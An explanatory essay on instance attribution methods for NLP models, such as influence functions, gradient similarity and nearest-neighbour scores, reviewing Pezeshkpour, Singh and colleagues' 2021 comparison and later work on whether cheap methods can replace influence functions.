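# Sameer Singh and Co-authors on Tracing Model Predictions to Training Data

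## How a prediction can be traced to training examples

Instance attribution methods score training examples by their importance to one prediction of a trained model. Feature attribution, which is better known, scores parts of the input, such as words, by their importance to the prediction. Researchers use both to explain models whose parameters nobody can interpret by reading them, and to find faults in their training data.

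Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, illustrate the difference with a tweet: "yo! that's sick". It reads as praise, but a hypothetical classifier labels it toxic, because training has tied toxicity to African American Vernacular English and to exclamation marks. Which words in the tweet mattered? Feature attribution might highlight "yo" and "!". And which training examples mattered? Instance attribution might return the training tweet "shut up!", and it then falls to the reader to work out whether the rudeness or the punctuation made that tweet relevant. (The authors' hybrid of the two, training-feature attribution, would highlight the "!" inside it.)

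### From words to training data

Sameer Singh is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Irvine. His faculty profile says he works mainly on the robustness and interpretability of models that reason with text (UC Irvine, *Sameer Singh*). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an early contribution of his to feature attribution, which explains a prediction of any classifier without looking inside it. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model can use only a few words, and its weights are those words' scores.

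In one of their test cases, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, but LIME could not show why. To find the reason, someone had to count words in the training set, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

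Singh's group turned to training data in work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts in the form subject, relation, object. Models predict missing facts by giving each entity and relation a vector (an embedding) and using the vectors to score how plausible a fact is. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) presented CRIAGE, a method that finds the known fact that would most change a predicted fact's score if it were removed and the model retrained. In the paper's example, the graph records that Ferdinand Maria is married to Princess Henriette and is the father of Violante Bavaria. The model predicts that Henriette is Violante's parent, and CRIAGE identifies Ferdinand's fatherhood as the fact whose removal changes that prediction.

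Retraining once per candidate fact would take far too long, so CRIAGE estimates how the prediction would change. It considers only facts that share their object with the prediction, and it assumes that removing one of them moves only that object's vector. The estimate then needs the second derivatives of the loss for only that short vector, and these form a small matrix that is easy to invert. Two graphs were small enough for the authors to remove facts one at a time and retrain. CRIAGE's rankings correlated with the rankings from retraining at 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. Influence functions, a more general method derived below, reached 0.99 but ran out of memory once the vectors had more than ten dimensions. Without their second derivatives, influence functions reached only 0.12 to 0.15 on one graph and 0.77 on the other. This fits poorly with the group's later finding that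 on text the second derivatives barely change the ranking.

The authors also used CRIAGE to detect errors. They planted one false fact beside each of 100 true ones, expecting the false fact to be the neighbour with the least influence on the true one. Choosing the least influential neighbour identified the false fact in 42% or 55% of cases, depending on how the false facts were built, compared with about 20% for choosing at random.

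Pezeshkpour's dissertation, *Introducing Gradient-Based Methods and Diagnostic Benchmarks to Trace Errors* (2022), combines CRIAGE with the group's two papers on text and treats training data as a possible source of a model's errors. Singh chaired the dissertation committee, and his National Science Foundation CAREER award has a similar purpose. The award is titled "Detecting, Understanding, and Fixing Vulnerabilities in Natural Language Processing Models" (UC Irvine, *ICS Professors Receive NSF CAREER Awards*, 2021). Its abstract (award number 2046873) includes among its aims tracing the causes of errors to individual training points and to artifacts in the data. The agency's repository lists it as one of three awards that supported the published version of *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2022).

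### The model and the tasks

Both text papers use BERT, a neural network that learned general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in a large body of text and predicting whether one sentence followed another. The authors fine-tune BERT, or adapt it to a particular task, by adding a linear classification layer on top and continuing training on labelled examples.

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) use two tasks in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. The first is sentiment classification, which means labelling a text as positive or negative. Their dataset for it, SST-2, has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews. The second is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For this they draw 10,000 training pairs from the 393,000 in a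 dataset called MNLI. Their fine-tuned models reach 90.6% accuracy on sentiment and 71.2% on inference, which leaves many errors to trace.

### The influence function

The most direct way to measure a training example's importance is to leave it out, train again and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every training example in SST-2 would take 6,920 training runs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated this change without retraining by using influence functions from robust statistics, and showed how to compute them for modern models.

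Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training searches for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). The gradient ∇R is the vector of rates at which R changes as each parameter changes. It is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.

Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters shift to some θ′, which minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The gradient of this new objective must be zero at θ′:

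0 = ∇R(θ′) + ε∇L(z, θ′)

When ε is small, θ′ lies close to θ̂. Write Δ for the shift θ′ − θ̂, and replace both gradients by their first-order approximations around θ̂:

0 ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ̂. The first term is zero, as above. The product of ε and Δ is negligible, because Δ shrinks along with ε. What remains is HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂), so the parameters move at the rate

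dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training example i. One more step, the chain rule, turns a change in parameters into a change in the loss on a test example with gradient gₜ:

IF = −gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

The sign often causes confusion. A negative value means that extra weight on the training example lowers the test loss, so the example is helpful. Removing an example is equivalent to setting ε to −1/n, which changes the test loss by about gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n. This change is positive for a helpful example, so removing it raises the loss. Many authors, including Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) in *RelatIF*, drop the minus sign so that helpful examples score positive.

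The scores also depend on which label goes into the test loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses the label that the model predicted, right or wrong, and also flips the sign of the score. A positive score then means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. For the misread tweet, the highest-scoring examples would be those that most support "toxic". Because there are only two labels, these are also the examples that most lower the model's confidence in the correct label.

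The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neither assumption holds for a neural network. Koh and Liang add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it positive definite, and they tested the method on a convolutional network that had not finished converging. Predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. This result is encouraging, but the network had 2,616 parameters, and BERT has tens of thousands of times as many.

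Size also causes a more practical problem, because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Pezeshkpour and colleagues put the storage for BERT's Hessian at about 12 petabytes, which is, if anything, too low. The smaller standard BERT has about 110 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 12 quadrillion entries, and 12 petabytes allows only one byte for each. Ordinary four-byte numbers would need nearly 50 petabytes.

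The calculation requires only the vector H⁻¹gₜ, however, not the whole matrix. To estimate this vector, an algorithm called LiSSA starts with v = gₜ, then repeatedly draws a random training example s with Hessian Hₛ and replaces v with gₜ + v − Hₛv. If v converges, then on average Hv = gₜ, so v is an estimate of H⁻¹gₜ. Each step requires only the product Hₛv, which takes about as much computation as a gradient and can be computed without writing out the matrix. The same v can then be used for every training example.

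Even so, the procedure was slow for BERT in the 2021 comparison, and became less stable with each layer included. The comparison therefore used influence functions computed over only the top five layers or only the final linear layer.

### Dropping the Hessian, and dividing out length

The obvious shortcut is to leave H out. The gradient dot product does this:

GD = gₜ · gᵢ

GD scores a training example high if a training step on it would also reduce the test loss, but it ignores the rest of the training set. The influence function accounts for the other examples through the Hessian H, which measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. This can reverse a ranking. In a model with two parameters, let the test gradient be (1, 1), let training examples A and B have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let H be diagonal with entries 4 and 1. GD gives A a score of 2 and B a score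 of 1, so A ranks first. The influence function divides the first coordinate by 4 before taking the product, so the scores have magnitudes of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and B ranks first. A falls behind because its gradient, though larger, lies in the direction where the training loss curves more sharply.

Gradient length causes a separate problem. Training examples that the model fits badly, because they are odd or mislabeled, have large losses and usually long gradients. A long vector has a large dot product with almost any other vector, so the same few outliers can rank highest for unrelated test examples. Barshan and colleagues measured this on an image classifier by taking the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. There could have been up to 50,000 different images, but influence functions returned 4,869, and the model gave their labels an average probability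 of only 0.511.

Their remedy is to ask which example most affects the test loss for a fixed amount of disturbance to the model as a whole. That question leads to normalization, which means dividing out a vector's length, as cosine similarity does. With it, the same experiment returned about 26,430 different images with an average probability of 0.928. The 2021 comparison uses a version that it calls RIF, for relative influence, along with a plain gradient cosine that needs no Hessian:

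RIF = cos(H^(−1/2)gₜ, H^(−1/2)gᵢ)

GC = cos(gₜ, gᵢ)

Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0), A is (0.9, 0.1) and B is (5, 12). B has a larger dot product with the test gradient than A does, 5 against 0.9, although B points mostly in another direction. Cosine similarity is higher for A, at 0.99 against 0.38.

Normalizing does not make up for leaving out the Hessian. In the earlier case, with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), GC scores both examples at 0.71, while RIF still ranks B higher, at 0.89 to 0.45. Normalizing also has a drawback for cleaning a dataset. It lowers the scores of outliers that have a large effect on the whole model, and a mislabelled outlier may be exactly what the person cleaning the data wants to find. Barshan and colleagues designed their measure to explain predictions to end users, and they accept that high-loss examples can be the right ones to return for debugging.

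### Representer points and plain similarity

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, take a different route. Instead of estimating what would happen under different training, they split the existing prediction into one contribution per training example. Let fᵢ be the representation of example i, the vector that reaches the model's final linear layer, and let W be that layer's weights. Suppose that training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty λ‖W‖² on the size of those weights. Wherever training comes to rest, the gradient with respect to W is zero, so the penalty's gradient, 2λW, exactly balances the average gradient of the loss. Solving for W gives a weighted sum of the training representations:

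W = Σ αᵢfᵢᵀ, with αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂L/∂(output for example i)

The model's raw output for a test example, before its conversion to probabilities, is W times fₜ. It therefore splits into terms of the form

REP = αᵢ(fᵢ · fₜ)

A positive term raises the score of a given class, and a negative term lowers it. Yeh and colleagues used the negative terms to study an image of an antelope that their model had classified as a deer. The training images that lowered the "antelope" score the most showed antelopes together with other animals and were labelled as the other animal.

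This decomposition is exact and requires neither a small ε nor a Hessian, but it holds only if the model is trained with the penalty and training has converged. In practice, that often means refitting the last layer. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists numerical stability as an advantage of the method. It lists as a disadvantage that the scores depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions can use the whole model.

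The cheapest methods drop the loss as well. Similarity-based methods rank training examples by how close their representations lie to that of the test example. The 2021 comparison tries three measures, with NN standing for nearest neighbour:

NN EUC = −‖fₜ − fᵢ‖²

NN COS = cos(fₜ, fᵢ)

NN DOT = fₜ · fᵢ

Pezeshkpour and colleagues state that a similar example is not guaranteed to have had any influence. Still, these similarity scores are related to the gradient methods. For the final linear layer under the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient is its prediction error (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer) multiplied by its representation. If eₜ and eᵢ are the errors for the test and training examples, GD on that layer equals (eₜ · eᵢ)(fₜ · fᵢ). REP multiplies fₜ · fᵢ by a weight proportional to eᵢ, and NN DOT is fₜ · fᵢ alone.

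GD and REP differ from NN EUC and NN COS because they take into account the model's error on each training sentence. NN EUC and NN COS will rank a training sentence that matches the test sentence word for word at or near the top. GD and REP will rank the same sentence low if the model already fits it almost perfectly, because its error is then near zero. NN EUC and NN COS also don't directly use labels, so two training sentences with the same representation get the same score even if one is labeled "positive" and the other "negative".

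## Do cheap and costly methods pick useful examples?

No dataset lists the training sentences that caused a given prediction, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues judged instance attribution methods by several indirect tests. An example can count as important in one test and unimportant in another. They compared five scores that use the loss (IF, RIF, GD, GC and REP) with three that use only similarity (NN EUC, NN COS and NN DOT), using their fine-tuned BERT models for SST-2 and MNLI.

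### Do the rankings agree?

The authors first checked whether the methods agree. They drew 100 test examples and 500 training examples from each dataset, scored every pair with every method, and computed Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings.

IF and GD ranked the training examples similarly, as did RIF and GC, so leaving out the Hessian changed the rankings little. IF over the top five layers also agreed closely with IF over the last layer alone. Similarity scores correlated only modestly with the gradient-based ones. These results favour GD over nearest neighbours if importance is defined by the influence function.

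IF and GD may agree because of how the authors estimated H⁻¹gₜ, rather than because the Hessian is unimportant. They used LiSSA with a large scaling factor to help it converge. This factor shrinks the Hessian's contribution at each step, so if the procedure stops early, the estimate stays close to a multiple of gₜ. IF would then resemble GD whatever the Hessian looked like. The paper does not give the number of steps, so this is only a possibility.

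After this point the authors used only the last-layer versions of the gradient methods, so they did not run the quality tests below on IF over five layers, which takes more compute. The argument that it would have done no better than the last-layer version rests on the correlation between the two.

### Removing examples and retraining

In the removal test, a training example is important if the prediction depends on it. For each of 50 test examples per dataset, the authors removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and recorded the change in the probability of the label that the original model had predicted. Removing the examples chosen by a better method should lower that probability more.

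| Score | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| NN EUC | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| NN COS | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| NN DOT | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| IF | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| REP | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
| RIF | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
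| GD | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| GC | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues write that all methods "seem effective, compared to random sampling", which is right when 500 examples are removed but not when 50 are. With 50 removed on MNLI, IF matches random removal, GC and GD have slightly less effect, and REP has almost none. With 50 removed on SST-2, NN EUC equals random removal to the third decimal, though it produces the largest fall at 500. The random baseline has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so IF, GD and NN DOT are also within two standard deviations of it on SST-2.

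The ranking of the methods on MNLI also depends on how many examples are removed. When 50 are removed, all three similarity scores beat all five gradient-based ones, but when 500 are removed, GD, IF and RIF beat every similarity score. The paper's overall conclusion that simple similarity is surprisingly competitive therefore fits SST-2 and small removals on MNLI, but not large ones.

The falls on SST-2 are very large. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, an average fall of 0.54 leaves the original label with an average probability of at most 0.46. Removing about 7% of the training set was enough to overturn the typical prediction. Part of the fall may come from a change in the balance of labels. After fine-tuning, a sentence's nearest neighbours mostly share its label, so removing 500 of them makes that label rarer in training, while random removal takes out examples of both labels. The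 paper does not include a baseline that removes 500 random examples with the predicted label, which would have shown how much this matters.

An earlier removal test by Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, found much smaller effects. They removed the most helpful 1,000 of 10,000 training examples and averaged the results over five random seeds. Confidence fell by 6.0% on sentiment, compared with 1.7% for random removal, and by 11.6% on inference, where random removal had almost no effect. They removed twice as many examples as the 2021 comparison did but saw roughly a ninth of its effect on sentiment. The later paper does not discuss the gap. The two studies differ in the layers they trained, the layers they scored and the size of the sentiment training set, and it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

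Retraining also adds noise, because two runs on identical data give different models. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) measured the effects of leaving out single examples in runs that differed in random seed, data order or batch size, and found correlations below 0.15 between runs. This noise matters most when few examples are removed, which is one more reason to distrust the 50-example columns, where each method has a single average and no spread.

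Researchers now use far more computation to address this problem. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a removal test on 50 training examples that took 2,550 training runs. For each of 50 seeds, the test trained one model on all the data and 50 models that were each missing one example. The standard test today is the linear datamodeling score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes it as the correlation between a method's predictions and the expected outputs of models retrained on many different subsets of the data. The usual version trains five models per subset, each with a different seed.

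### Random weights and near copies

A method meant to explain a model should give different results for a different model. To check this, Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked the training examples once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialized one, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation should be near zero.

NN DOT came closest to zero, with correlations of 0.005 on SST-2 and −0.002 on MNLI. IF, GD and REP had correlations of −0.296, −0.290 and −0.217 on SST-2, which the authors counted against unnormalized gradient scores. But on MNLI no method exceeded 0.053, so the test barely distinguished the methods there.

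The test comes from work that treated it as a minimum requirement, and it can't support a much stronger conclusion, because random scores would also pass. It is also not obvious that the correlation should be zero, since *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports that even untrained models gave better attribution scores than chance on one of its tasks. NN DOT's advantage did not carry over to other data. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) ran the same test on image, text and tabular data, and the last-layer dot product failed. Its highest correlation was 0.85, on a small table of vehicle measurements, and its correlations on the two text datasets were 0.25 and 0.07. The correlation for IF stayed within 0.06 of zero on all six datasets, so the negative correlation on SST-2 is not a general property of influence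 functions.

NN DOT did far worse when the authors used training examples as test examples. Here the important example is the test example's own copy in the training set, and the score is how often a method ranks that copy first. On SST-2, NN EUC and NN COS ranked it first every time, GC 95.9% of the time and RIF 95.8%. NN DOT ranked it first 0.73% of the time, and IF, GD and REP 0.01%, or about one sentence in the whole training set. (The appendix text lists GC among the failures, but its tables show that GD failed and GC did well.) The pattern on MNLI was the same.

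The authors also altered each sentence slightly. Adding or replacing a random word barely changed the results. Deleting a random word lowered NN EUC to 66.5% and GC to 65.3% on SST-2, and the authors don't explain why deletion does more damage than replacement.

This test favours similarity by design, since a gradient score should rank a sentence low when the model already fits it almost perfectly. The result is still damaging for IF, GD and REP because the authors attribute it to a few training examples with very large gradients, which ranked highest whatever the test sentence.

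### The word-overlap shortcut

The last test checks whether a method can find the training examples behind a known mistake. It uses HANS, a test set for natural language inference introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using a shortcut, answering that the premise implies the hypothesis whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words.

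HANS contains 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but half of the hypotheses do not follow from their premises. Ten templates test word overlap in general. The other 20 test two narrower shortcuts, which apply when the hypothesis is either an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS's general overlap pairs, it scored 95% when the shortcut gives the right answer and 16% when the shortcut gives the wrong one. It scored 0% on pairs whose sentences differed only in having the subject and object swapped. Expert annotators scored 97% on a sample of HANS.

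The weakness seems to come largely from the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. When they added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT ten times on MNLI without such additions and got an average of 52% on HANS, barely above chance, while GPT-4o reached 82% with no training examples.

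Han and colleagues had already used influence functions to look for this shortcut, reasoning that if a model relies on overlap for a prediction, the most influential training examples should show overlap too. In one case, the test pair was about a secretary encouraging a manager, and the top supporting training example was "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. Across 30 HANS pairs, the training examples with the strongest influence, helpful or harmful, tended to have high overlap. The tendency was about five times as strong for HANS as for ordinary MNLI pairs, and it weakened sharply when they inserted a "not" into the hypotheses. They warned that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

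Pezeshkpour and colleagues extended this analysis to the other methods. They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs labelled entailment or non-entailment, ran it on 1,000 HANS pairs, and kept the pairs it wrongly labelled as entailment. For each of these, they measured the overlap in the top-ranked training example. Random training examples had an average overlap of 0.40. The top-ranked examples averaged 0.43 for IF, GD and REP and 0.44 for NN DOT, hardly more than chance. GC and RIF reached 0.55, and NN EUC and NN COS reached 0.56.

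The authors repeated the similarity searches with sentence-BERT, which produces general-purpose sentence vectors, and did not fine-tune it. Its neighbours were near random, at 0.38 to 0.39. So the fine-tuned model's neighbours have high overlap because that model has learned to represent overlap, not because of ordinary resemblance between sentences. Nobody removed those neighbours and retrained the model to see if the mistakes went away, so we don't know whether the neighbours caused them.

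IF's poor result is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which influence functions did point to overlap. Han and colleagues computed influence over BERT's last four layers as well as the final one, and looked at both harmful and helpful examples. If the extra layers made the difference, the last-layer version is a worse substitute than the correlations suggested.

### What large vectors do to a ranking

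In the overlap test, GC and RIF, which use gradients, did as well as NN EUC and NN COS, which use only similarity. NN DOT also uses only similarity, but it did as badly as IF, GD and REP. These results don't match the paper's summary of the test as a success for similarity over gradients. The near-copy test split the eight methods into the same two groups. In all four of the weaker methods, a training example with a very long vector can dominate the scores. Cosines avoid this, and so does Euclidean distance, because a very long vector is far from nearly everything.

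Hanawa and colleagues worked out when this goes wrong. Take any score that is a dot product of two vectors, as IF and GD are. Training example j will outrank a better match i if

‖φᵢ‖ < ‖φⱼ‖ cos(φₜ, φⱼ)

where φ is the vector that the method assigns to each example and t is the test example. If j's vector is ten times as long as i's, a cosine just above 0.1 is enough to beat a perfect match. On an image dataset, they found that such extreme vectors were rare and that IF and GD selected almost nothing else.

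They recommend GC. In their main tests, they checked whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the same class as the test example, and whether it belongs to the same hidden subclass (for example, a cat for a cat when the model has learned only "animal" and "vehicle"). GC averaged 99.6% on the first test and 75.3% on the second, compared with 88.8% and 63.6% for last-layer cosine similarity and 37.2% and 30.9% for IF. These tests measure whether an explanation looks sensible to a user, not whether the example affected the prediction. GC also has a built-in advantage on the first test because it uses the training labels and plain similarity does not.

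That advantage is easy to see with two labels. For a linear last layer, GC equals the cosine between the two prediction errors times the cosine between the two representations. When there are only two labels, the errors of two examples point in the same direction if their labels match and in opposite directions if they don't. Leaving aside the layer's bias term,

GC = NN COS if the labels match, and −NN COS if they differ.

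On SST-2 and in the overlap test, GC is cosine similarity with a check on the label, so the two methods' near-identical scores of 0.55 and 0.56 are expected. Calling one a gradient method and the other a similarity method makes them sound more different than they are.

A later comparison, *IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), found the same near-tie. It used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and trained new models on only the 100 top-ranked examples for each test sentence. On SST-2, these models reproduced the full model's prediction 98.6% of the time with NN COS and 99.8% with GC, against 28% for random examples. These results are less impressive than they sound, since 100 examples that all have the same label will teach a model to predict that label. REP reached 99%, but it returned much the same examples for different inputs. For pairs of similar test sentences, its top 1,000 examples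 overlapped by 66%, compared with 10% for NN COS and GC.

Removal is the exception. On MNLI, removing the top 500 examples chosen by GD lowered the prediction by 0.446, while removing those chosen by GC lowered it by only 0.279. Examples with large gradients may explain one prediction poorly but still have a large effect on the model. Barshan and colleagues found such an effect when they removed the single most influential training image for a test image and retrained a simple digit classifier. Removing images chosen by IF changed the model's parameters, and its losses across the training set, about ten times as much as removing images chosen by their normalized score. GD's larger drop on MNLI could partly reflect general damage to the model. Testing the retrained models on unrelated examples would show whether it does, but the 2021 paper reports results only for the targeted examples.

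### Running times

Pezeshkpour and colleagues timed the methods on a 2015 graphics card. For each SST-2 test example, IF over the top five layers took about 5 minutes, IF over the last layer took under 0.01 seconds, and similarity took under 0.0001 seconds. At those rates, all 1,821 test examples would take about 6 days with the five-layer version and under 0.2 seconds with similarity.

The last-layer version would need less than 20 seconds for the same job. Nearly all of the time saved therefore comes from ignoring the deeper layers, and keeping the gradients and the labels adds little time.

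## Can the cheap methods replace influence functions?

Given the 2021 comparison, an obvious shortcut is to look up nearest neighbours instead of computing influence functions. Anyone who does this with a large language model assumes that the last layer can represent the whole model, that the Hessian is unnecessary, and that the training examples most similar to a test input are the ones that influenced the prediction. Later work gives reason to doubt each of these assumptions.

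### Is the last layer enough?

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued that the last layer is a bad choice. They worked with TracIn, which sums GD over several points during training. When almost every training example uses a weight, the examples' gradients can cancel, so the weight hardly moves. Each example still has a large gradient on that weight, which inflates its influence score. Yeh and colleagues measured this "cancellation effect" by adding up the lengths of all the training examples' gradient steps and dividing by the distance the weights actually moved. In a small network that sorts news stories, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last.

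They therefore proposed using the first layer, which in a language model is a table with one vector per word. A text has a gradient only on the vectors of the words it contains, so the score becomes a sum over the words that two texts share:

TracIn-WE = Σ (gradient of the test text on word w) · (gradient of the training text on word w)

This score depends on context as well as on shared words, because the gradients pass back through every later layer. For example, two inference pairs with the hypotheses "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read" score 0.34 against each other on the word "not". The first scores only −0.05 against a pair in which "not" is part of the phrase "not only". Texts with no words in common can still get a score, because every input has the same start and end markers.

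The removal tests favoured the first layer by a wide margin. On toxic comments, the authors took out the 10 to 100 most helpful of 50,000 training examples and retrained ten times per setting. The probability of the correct label fell by 0.100 on average with the word-embedding score, 0.013 with last-layer TracIn and 0.008 with last-layer influence functions. On MNLI, a variant that keeps only ten words per text produced a fall of 0.198, while removing last-layer TracIn's choices raised the probability slightly. (The 2021 comparison saw much larger falls from last-layer scores, but it removed up to 7% of SST-2, against at most 0.2% of the toxic comments here.)

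One of their controls weakens the case for last-layer methods. It multiplies a standard measure of word overlap by the match between the two examples' prediction errors, and uses no internal representation. On toxic comments it produced a fall of 0.067, five times that of last-layer TracIn. On MNLI, where one "not" can reverse the answer, it produced almost no fall.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the choice of layer and the explanation. They planted wrong labels in eight standard language datasets and fine-tuned four models, the largest being Mistral 7B. They then removed the 30% of training examples that scored as least useful for a validation set, and retrained. The word-embedding layer did have the lowest cancellation ratio, but the ratio correlated only weakly with accuracy after filtering (between −0.3 and 0.3). On Mistral, the early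 and middle attention layers did best, beating the worst choice, usually the final classification layer, by 10 to 15%. The paper also proves that adding a weight with high cancellation can make noisy and clean examples easier to tell apart, so such weights are not always harmful, though they may still usually be.

The middle layers are not a safe default either. On RoBERTa-Large, the best results came from the last quarter of the attention layers, and on Llama-3.2 1B, no method beat removing examples at random. Also, Yeh and colleagues looked for the examples behind one prediction, which is instance attribution in the strict sense, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that lower accuracy in general. A layer that works well for one of these tasks could work poorly for the other.

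The last layer did badly partly because its scores were averaged. When each validation example instead voted for the training examples it found least useful, last-layer TracIn on Mistral rose from twelfth place to joint first. Presumably a few enormous scores had outweighed the rest of the average, as long vectors did in the 2021 tests. Voting doesn't help explain a single prediction, because only one example would be voting.

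So I would not carry the 2021 shortcut over to other models.

 Both teams found plain last-layer scores weak, and neither found a layer that works for every model.

### Does the Hessian matter?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They compared GD with two estimates of the influence function, LiSSA and DataInf. DataInf averages the inverses of many small Hessians instead of inverting their average, because the average of the inverses has a formula that takes little compute.

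GD and LiSSA gave almost the same results. In a search for harmful training data on Mistral, described below, their accuracies were identical to the first decimal at all three mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. But Li and colleagues ran LiSSA for only ten steps, so the agreement may again come from stopping early and be little evidence about whether the Hessian matters. DataInf's results did differ from GD's, so including a Hessian changed the answers, but it didn't reliably improve them. With one harmful example in four, DataInf scored 52.5% on Llama, compared with 29.2% for GD, but only 7.5% on Mistral, compared with 35.0% for GD.

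The paper also gives a theoretical reason why leaving out the Hessian should make little difference to the ranking. The loss of a large model curves in relatively few directions. According to the argument, adding the usual small constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal therefore makes its inverse close to the identity matrix divided by λ, so the influence function ranks examples as GD does.

This argument has a gap. In a direction with curvature h, the true inverse is 1/(h + λ), and 1/λ is a good substitute only if h is much smaller than λ. With h = 10 and λ = 0.1, the true value is about 0.099 and the substitute is 10. Few directions may have such high curvature, but training gradients tend to lie in them, since under cross-entropy loss the Hessian is approximately built from those gradients. The approximation can therefore be worst in the directions that contribute most to the score. The paper's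 illustration uses random matrices, so it cannot settle whether this happens in practice.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, directly compared the scores of 12 methods, which were based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on each of five tasks and scored 1,000 documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models. They tested whether two methods arrange the documents similarly in space, whether they produce the same full ranking, and whether one method's scores predict which of two documents the other ranks higher.

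Comparisons of gradient scores with and without the Hessian give different results depending on the measure. The paper's discussion calls the correlation between full rankings negligible, yet the arrangements are similar and the pairwise choices are highly predictable. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the Hessian changes the scores but preserves information about which of two examples matters more, so a low rank correlation doesn't necessarily rule out a substitute.

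That conclusion needs care, because a ranking is a set of pairwise choices. One of their ranking measures, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. If τ is near zero, the methods agree on about half of the pairs, as they would by chance, so it is unclear how one method could predict the other's choices well.

For each test example, the test fits a logistic regression with one weight on the difference between two scores. Because that weight can be negative, a method that ordered every pair backwards would pass perfectly. If the reversal were consistent, the average correlation would be strongly negative. It is negligible, which suggests that the two methods agree for some test examples and reverse each other for others. Someone who has computed only the faster method's scores cannot know which case applies, and the top-scoring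 example might be near the bottom of the influence-function ranking.

Predictability also varied by task. On a broad set of instruction data, gradients adjusted for the Adam optimizer predicted the Hessian-based choice only 56% of the time, 11 to 20 percentage points less than on the other tasks. IF and GD gave nearly identical results in the 2021 paper, but not with these models. The study doesn't show which of the two is more accurate, because it measures only how often they agree and uses DataInf's approximation of the Hessian.

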